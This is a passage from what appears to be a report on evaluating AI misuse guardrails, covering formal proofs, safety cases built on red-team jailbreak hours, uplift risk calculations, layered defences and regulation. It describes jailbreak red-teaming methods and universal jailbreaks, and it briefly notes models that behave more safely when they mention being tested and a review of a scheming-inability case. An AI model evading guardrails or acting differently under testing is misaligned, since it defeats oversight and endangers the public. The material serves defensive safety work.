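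Making proofs easier to produce removes much of what made the Orange Book's highest class impractical. Neumann's objection that products change too fast for complete proofs is also much weaker if an AI can revise the proof whenever a developer changes the code. Developers could try to prove that no text leaves the server after the classifier flags it, that unverified accounts cannot reach a restricted model, and that an interpreter like CaMeL's enforces its policies. The first proof would have ruled out the mistake that let 128 tokens through.

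None of those theorems requires a definition of harm. A theorem about the classifier itself would require one, and a proof checker can't check whether the definition captures what people meant. Suppose a developer wants a program that computes absolute values, but specifies only that the result is never negative. A program that always returns zero satisfies that specification, and an AI could prove that it does. People would soon notice the omission in a one-line specification, but they might miss a similar one in a long document about dangerous biology.

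An AI that must produce finished proofs may also choose specifications that are easy to prove, or derive them from the finished program, as the mathematicians at the System Development Corporation did. Such a specification is a poor check on whether the program is right.

AI can also help write better specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose and criticise them, and to find cases where two candidates give different results. The last idea seems especially useful, because a person can judge a specific paragraph more easily than an abstract definition. But people may still disagree about the paragraph, as Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how much Fable 5's answers to Amazon's researchers mattered.

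## Safety cases that use red teaming as one premise

A developer that cannot prove that its guardrails are adequate can still write down why it believes they are, in enough detail for others to find weaknesses in the argument. Safety engineers call this document a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies methods from safety engineering to AI, defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written safety cases for decades.

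A safety case starts with a broad claim, for example that a model will cause less than one extra attack every 20 years. The argument breaks this into claims narrow enough to support with evidence. One might be that an amateur would need at least 100 hours to get past the guardrails, with a red team's records as the evidence. Another might be that only a few hundred people a year would try.

When a developer announces only that its testers found nothing and that the model is safe to release, readers have to guess how the first statement supports the second. A safety case states the reasoning that connects them, so someone who doubts the conclusion can name the claim they reject, and the developer can look for evidence about that claim.

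### The AI Security Institute's principles

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommend five steps:

1. State what the guardrails must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the guardrails, including those that control access and those that keep the others effective as attacks change.
3. Gather evidence that the guardrails work.
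4. Plan when to test them again.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

Red teaming belongs to the third step, along with fixed benchmarks and automated attacks. AISI wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or to assess the developer's evidence, and it sees value in letting them criticise the final justification.

The five steps don't specify how much evidence is enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents one way to decide this, developed with researchers from Redwood Research, MATS and MIT.

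### Turning red-team hours into expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose model, without guardrails, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer has to show that, with guardrails, the expected harm stays below a threshold $T$.

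The red team measures how much effort it takes to evade the guardrails. Experts on the threat write a set of requests that a novice would need answered. Each tester tries to get the answers, and the developer records how many requests the tester has fulfilled after each hour of trying. Answers get a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model gives). The result is a curve for each tester, showing requests fulfilled against hours spent, rather than a count of breaks.

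When the developer would have banned a tester's account, it tells the tester and adds hours to their total. It doesn't enforce the ban, because testers would then spend less time looking for jailbreaks. A second red team estimates how many hours to add by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts.

Several rules are meant to make the testers at least as dangerous as a novice. The developer hires people with a record of jailbreaking, pays them for success and excludes anyone who owns shares in the company. The testers may buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a criminal could, and may start with the easiest requests, although a real attacker would need the answers in a useful order.

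An uplift model then converts effort into harm. Let $a$ be the number of attempts a year, $D$ the damage from a successful one, $f(t)$ the distribution of how long people keep trying, and $p(t)$ the chance of success after time $t$. The yearly risk is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

The developer calculates this once for a world without the model and once for a world with the guarded model. The difference is the harm that the model adds. The red team's result enters through $p(t)$. If an attacker makes $Q$ requests a day, then $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days without guardrails. If evading the guardrails takes a further $E(r)$ days, then

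$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Suppose an attack needs 90 answers and the attacker asks for three a day. That takes 30 days without guardrails. If evading the guardrails adds 20 days, the attacker needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success. The guardrails work by discouraging people who would have kept going for 30 days but not for 50.

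A single universal jailbreak therefore greatly weakens the argument, because once an attacker has one, further requests take almost no extra time. Davies reported a delay of about five hours for one model's biology guardrails. A one-off delay of that length would barely slow someone prepared to work for at least two weeks, though a novice would probably need longer than an AISI expert. The developer in the example tries to make attackers spend that time repeatedly by retraining its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks.

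Red teaming therefore continues after release. The testers track new jailbreaks as criminals would and update their curves. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed $T$, the developer has a month to improve the guardrails or restrict access. AISI calls the result a continuous signal of risk, which describes it better than "certificate" because any new jailbreak can change the conclusion.

### A small example with invented numbers

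A simpler version of the calculation is enough to show how much depends on the red team. All of these numbers are invented:

- 200 people a year want to use a model to prepare an attack.
- For every 20 hours that the guardrails cost them, half of those still trying give up.
- Monitoring catches half of the people who don't give up.
- The model's help raises everyone else's chance of success by 1 percentage point.
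- The developer will accept at most 0.05 extra attacks a year, or one every 20 years.

If $s$ is the share of people who don't give up, the expected number of extra attacks a year is

$$200 \times s \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = s$$

| Time the red team needed | Share who don't give up | Extra attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 0.99 |
| 7 hours | 78% | 0.78 |
| 40 hours | 25% | 0.25 |
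| 100 hours | 3% | 0.03 |
| 200 hours | 0.1% | 0.001 |

The first two times are those Davies reported for the improvement in guardrails over six months. In this example, that 42-fold increase in effort prevents only about a fifth of the expected attacks, because most attackers are willing to spend seven hours. Going from 40 hours to 100 is a much smaller proportional increase, but it prevents seven-eighths of them. So a developer can't tell how many attacks a gain in red-team hours will prevent without knowing how long attackers are willing to spend.

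The developer meets its limit if a break takes about 86 hours or more. If the testers work for 100 hours and find nothing, the rule of three says that result is consistent with up to three breaks per 100 hours. At that rate, an attacker as skilled as the testers would have a 46 per cent chance of finding a break before giving up, and the expected number of extra attacks would be 0.46 a year, nine times the limit. Entering 100 hours as the time to find a break would give 0.03 attacks a year, which is within the limit, but the test doesn't establish that a break takes that long.

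After 1,000 clean hours, the same cautious calculation gives 0.08, which is still too high. The developer would need more than 1,600 clean hours. To justify using a lower figure, the developer would need evidence other than the clean result.

### Whether the layers fail independently

The example multiplied the share of people who don't give up by the share whom monitoring misses, which assumes that the two are independent. But people who keep going for 100 hours are probably better than average at avoiding detection. If monitoring caught only 10 per cent of them instead of 50, the expected number of attacks would rise from 0.03 to 0.056 a year and the safety case would fail. The example could also overestimate the risk, because 100 hours of suspicious requests give the monitors more to notice.

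A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers as adopting defence in depth, which means combining several layers of guardrails so that the failure of one does less damage. How much this helps depends partly on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose that each of three layers lets through 5 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, one attack in 8,000 gets through all three. If instead half the attacks that beat the first layer also beat the second, and half of those beat the third, one in 80 gets through.

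Engineers call the second case common-cause failure. IAPS's *Response to NIST RFI* (2024), a policy institute's advice to the US standards agency, warned that such failures could overcome several layers at once. Gleave's point about probes, which read the same internal activity the model relies on, gives a specific reason to expect these failures.

Developers can avoid much of the problem by attacking all the layers together. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this can reveal weaknesses in a combination of parts that each work properly alone. Clymer and colleagues test all the layers together except account bans, so their main test doesn't rely on independence. For bans, they still have to assume that their estimate of the extra hours attackers need is about right for people who are good at jailbreaking. Some hackers in the Talos logs seemed to be using compromised business accounts, which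 suggests that some attackers may need far fewer extra hours than estimated.

### Whether the response is faster than the jailbreak

Clymer and colleagues' uplift model treats each attempt as independent, which is false once people share jailbreaks. Suppose, in the invented example, that someone publishes a working jailbreak once a year. While it works, the guardrails barely delay attackers, and the rate rises to one extra attack a year. If the developer takes a month to block it, the expected number of extra attacks that year rises from 0.03 to 0.11, more than twice the limit of 0.05. If the developer takes a week, the number is almost exactly at the limit.

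Clymer and colleagues get a more reassuring answer because they allow for the time an attack takes. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the guardrails useless, but novices still need weeks or months to finish their work. The risk therefore takes three months to reach the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough.

But they got the three months from example settings, and they call the one month arbitrary. They also accept that this kind of safety case is hard to make if someone could do serious harm with a few requests or within a few days. That may often be true of help with a cyberattack. Their argument is much better suited to slow projects, such as making a biological weapon.

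The month also starts only when the developer learns of the danger. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre think bug bounties could help. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe also buys jailbreaks on black markets once their price falls to what a novice might pay. Neither method would alert the developer to an attacker who tells nobody. Anthropic had Fable 5 back on sale with a new classifier within three weeks of Amazon reporting its technique, but a criminal would not have reported it.

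Blocking one jailbreak may not help for long either. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer facing attackers with such a tool would need to block the whole family of jailbreaks it can produce, rather than blocking them one at a time, which would be penetrate and patch however quickly it was done.

### Threat estimates without data

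The numbers about attackers are the weakest part of the case. Clymer and colleagues support them mainly with expert judgement, which they also use to argue that the test requests are representative and that the uplift model is conservative. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false but that developers can make all of them conservative.

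It is not always obvious which choice is conservative. In the invented example, half of the remaining attackers gave up every 20 hours. Suppose instead that the share still trying after $h$ hours is

$$\frac{20}{20+h}$$

Half the attackers still give up within the first 20 hours, so a survey about only the typical attacker couldn't distinguish the two assumptions. But after 100 hours, 17 per cent are still trying, rather than 3 per cent. The expected number of attacks is then 0.17 a year, and to meet the limit, the guardrails would have to take attackers 380 hours to bypass instead of 86. The conclusion depends on the most persistent attackers, and experts probably know least about them.

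A safety case about novices also doesn't cover anyone else. Clymer and colleagues include a separate claim, based on experts' interpretation of capability tests, that the model adds no serious risk except by helping novices in one particular way. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) found that company thresholds for cyber risk mostly concern people with little skill and generally leave out the well-resourced groups that may be capable of the greatest harm. Such groups may gain less from a model, but a safety case would have to show that separately.

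Clymer and colleagues reply that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. That seems right if the developer uses the model to find out which assumptions matter. In the invented example, doubling the number of attackers only doubles the risk, while a different assumption about their patience multiplies it by more than five. A developer could reasonably spend its next month studying how long criminals persist rather than how many there are. Reporting the final figure as if someone had measured it would be a mistake. Making every assumption cautious can also backfire, since the estimates may then raise so many false alarms that people stop believing them.

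### Nimrod and confirmation bias

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. They may show confirmation bias by looking for evidence that supports the case's main claim and stopping when they have enough.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger but didn't. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and the work had become a paperwork exercise.

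Those 30 years were a kind of clean result. They were evidence of safety, but they also made people search less carefully for the hazard that was there. A developer with 1,000 clean hours of red teaming could make the same mistake when it checks the other premises of its case.

One reply is to have an independent reviewer attack the argument as well as the guardrails. The ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) revised an existing code of conduct for British safety assessors who do such work, after a check against Haddon-Cave's findings. In AI, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly working against its developers. The reviewers found important gaps, which they blamed more on the state of the field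 than on the company. They also worried that published criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases.

The review shows that a capable developer can write a safety case with important gaps, but also that outsiders can find those gaps because the argument is written down. If developers choose and pay their reviewers, however, the reviewers may have the same reasons to be lenient as the commercial laboratories that evaluated products under the Common Criteria.

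Safety cases can also go out of date as models change. Clymer and colleagues' example assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, partly because models in 2024 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. A developer reusing the argument for a 2026 model would have to recheck that assumption, because researchers have since found models that behave more safely when they mention being tested.

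### What laws and companies accept as evidence

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) nearly requires a safety case, though it doesn't use the term. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

A company that signs can release a model only if it has judged the large-scale risks acceptable. It has to estimate how likely and severe the harm is, although the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". It also has to allow for error, including the chance that attackers will get round the guardrails, and justify its conclusion in a report to the EU's AI Office.

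The Code requires guardrails to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. The more a release decision depends on a guardrail, the more thoroughly the company must test it. The testers must be at least as good at getting dangerous abilities out of the model as the attackers the company has in mind. The Code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, far longer than the roughly two days AISI had for its longer round on Fable 5.

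Qualified outsiders must take part in the evaluations unless the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or the company searched and found nobody suitable. In the second case, the company must account for the extra uncertainty. After release, it must also give outside evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest guardrails, unless the first exception applies.

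A clean red-team result isn't enough under the Code. Red teaming is one of several methods the Code lists, and the company must still connect the result to an estimate of risk. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This requirement helps guard against the complacency in the Nimrod case because the company has to consider how it could be wrong. However, "sufficiently robust" has no numerical threshold, and signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

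California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires much less. It applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that build very large models. They must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, how they review the adequacy of their guardrails before release, and how they use third parties to check them. For each new model, they must summarise the results and say how much outside evaluators took part. The law also requires them to follow their own framework and not to mislead anyone about it.

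These provisions set no standard for how good the guardrails must be. A developer whose framework treated a clean red-team result as enough would apparently comply, as long as it described that policy honestly and followed it. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, similarly argues that a company could say it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. ARI also objects that the law doesn't require third-party verification and that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy, though the company must publish its reasons for a material change. ARI preferred New York's RAISE Act, which required reasonable safety protocols in the version the state's legislature passed.

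SB 53 also treats uplift differently from Anthropic's jailbreak scale. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer could therefore point to a textbook that contains the information, but pointing to a competitor's chatbot doesn't seem to qualify.

The content of companies' own frameworks matters because the law relies on them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, note that new legislation increasingly treats them as a way to hold companies to account. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members test their guardrails and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Testing may involve internal teams, outside firms, academics or bug bounties, and many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers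 to have.

On this account, a clean result is only one input to the decision. Some developers have begun to write down the whole argument. Anthropic, for example, published its reasons for considering the remaining risk from Claude 4 low enough, and what it had to keep doing for the guardrails to stay effective. But each company still decides for itself what is acceptable, and the forum acknowledges that applying words such as "significant" in the thresholds takes a lot of judgement.

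Following the rules may not be enough to make a model safe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer, and meant it to satisfy both the EU Code and SB 53. METR warned that it did not believe the framework would reduce risks to acceptable levels. Some sections were only placeholders, but METR also warned that the guardrails it listed for each level of risk might not be sufficient.
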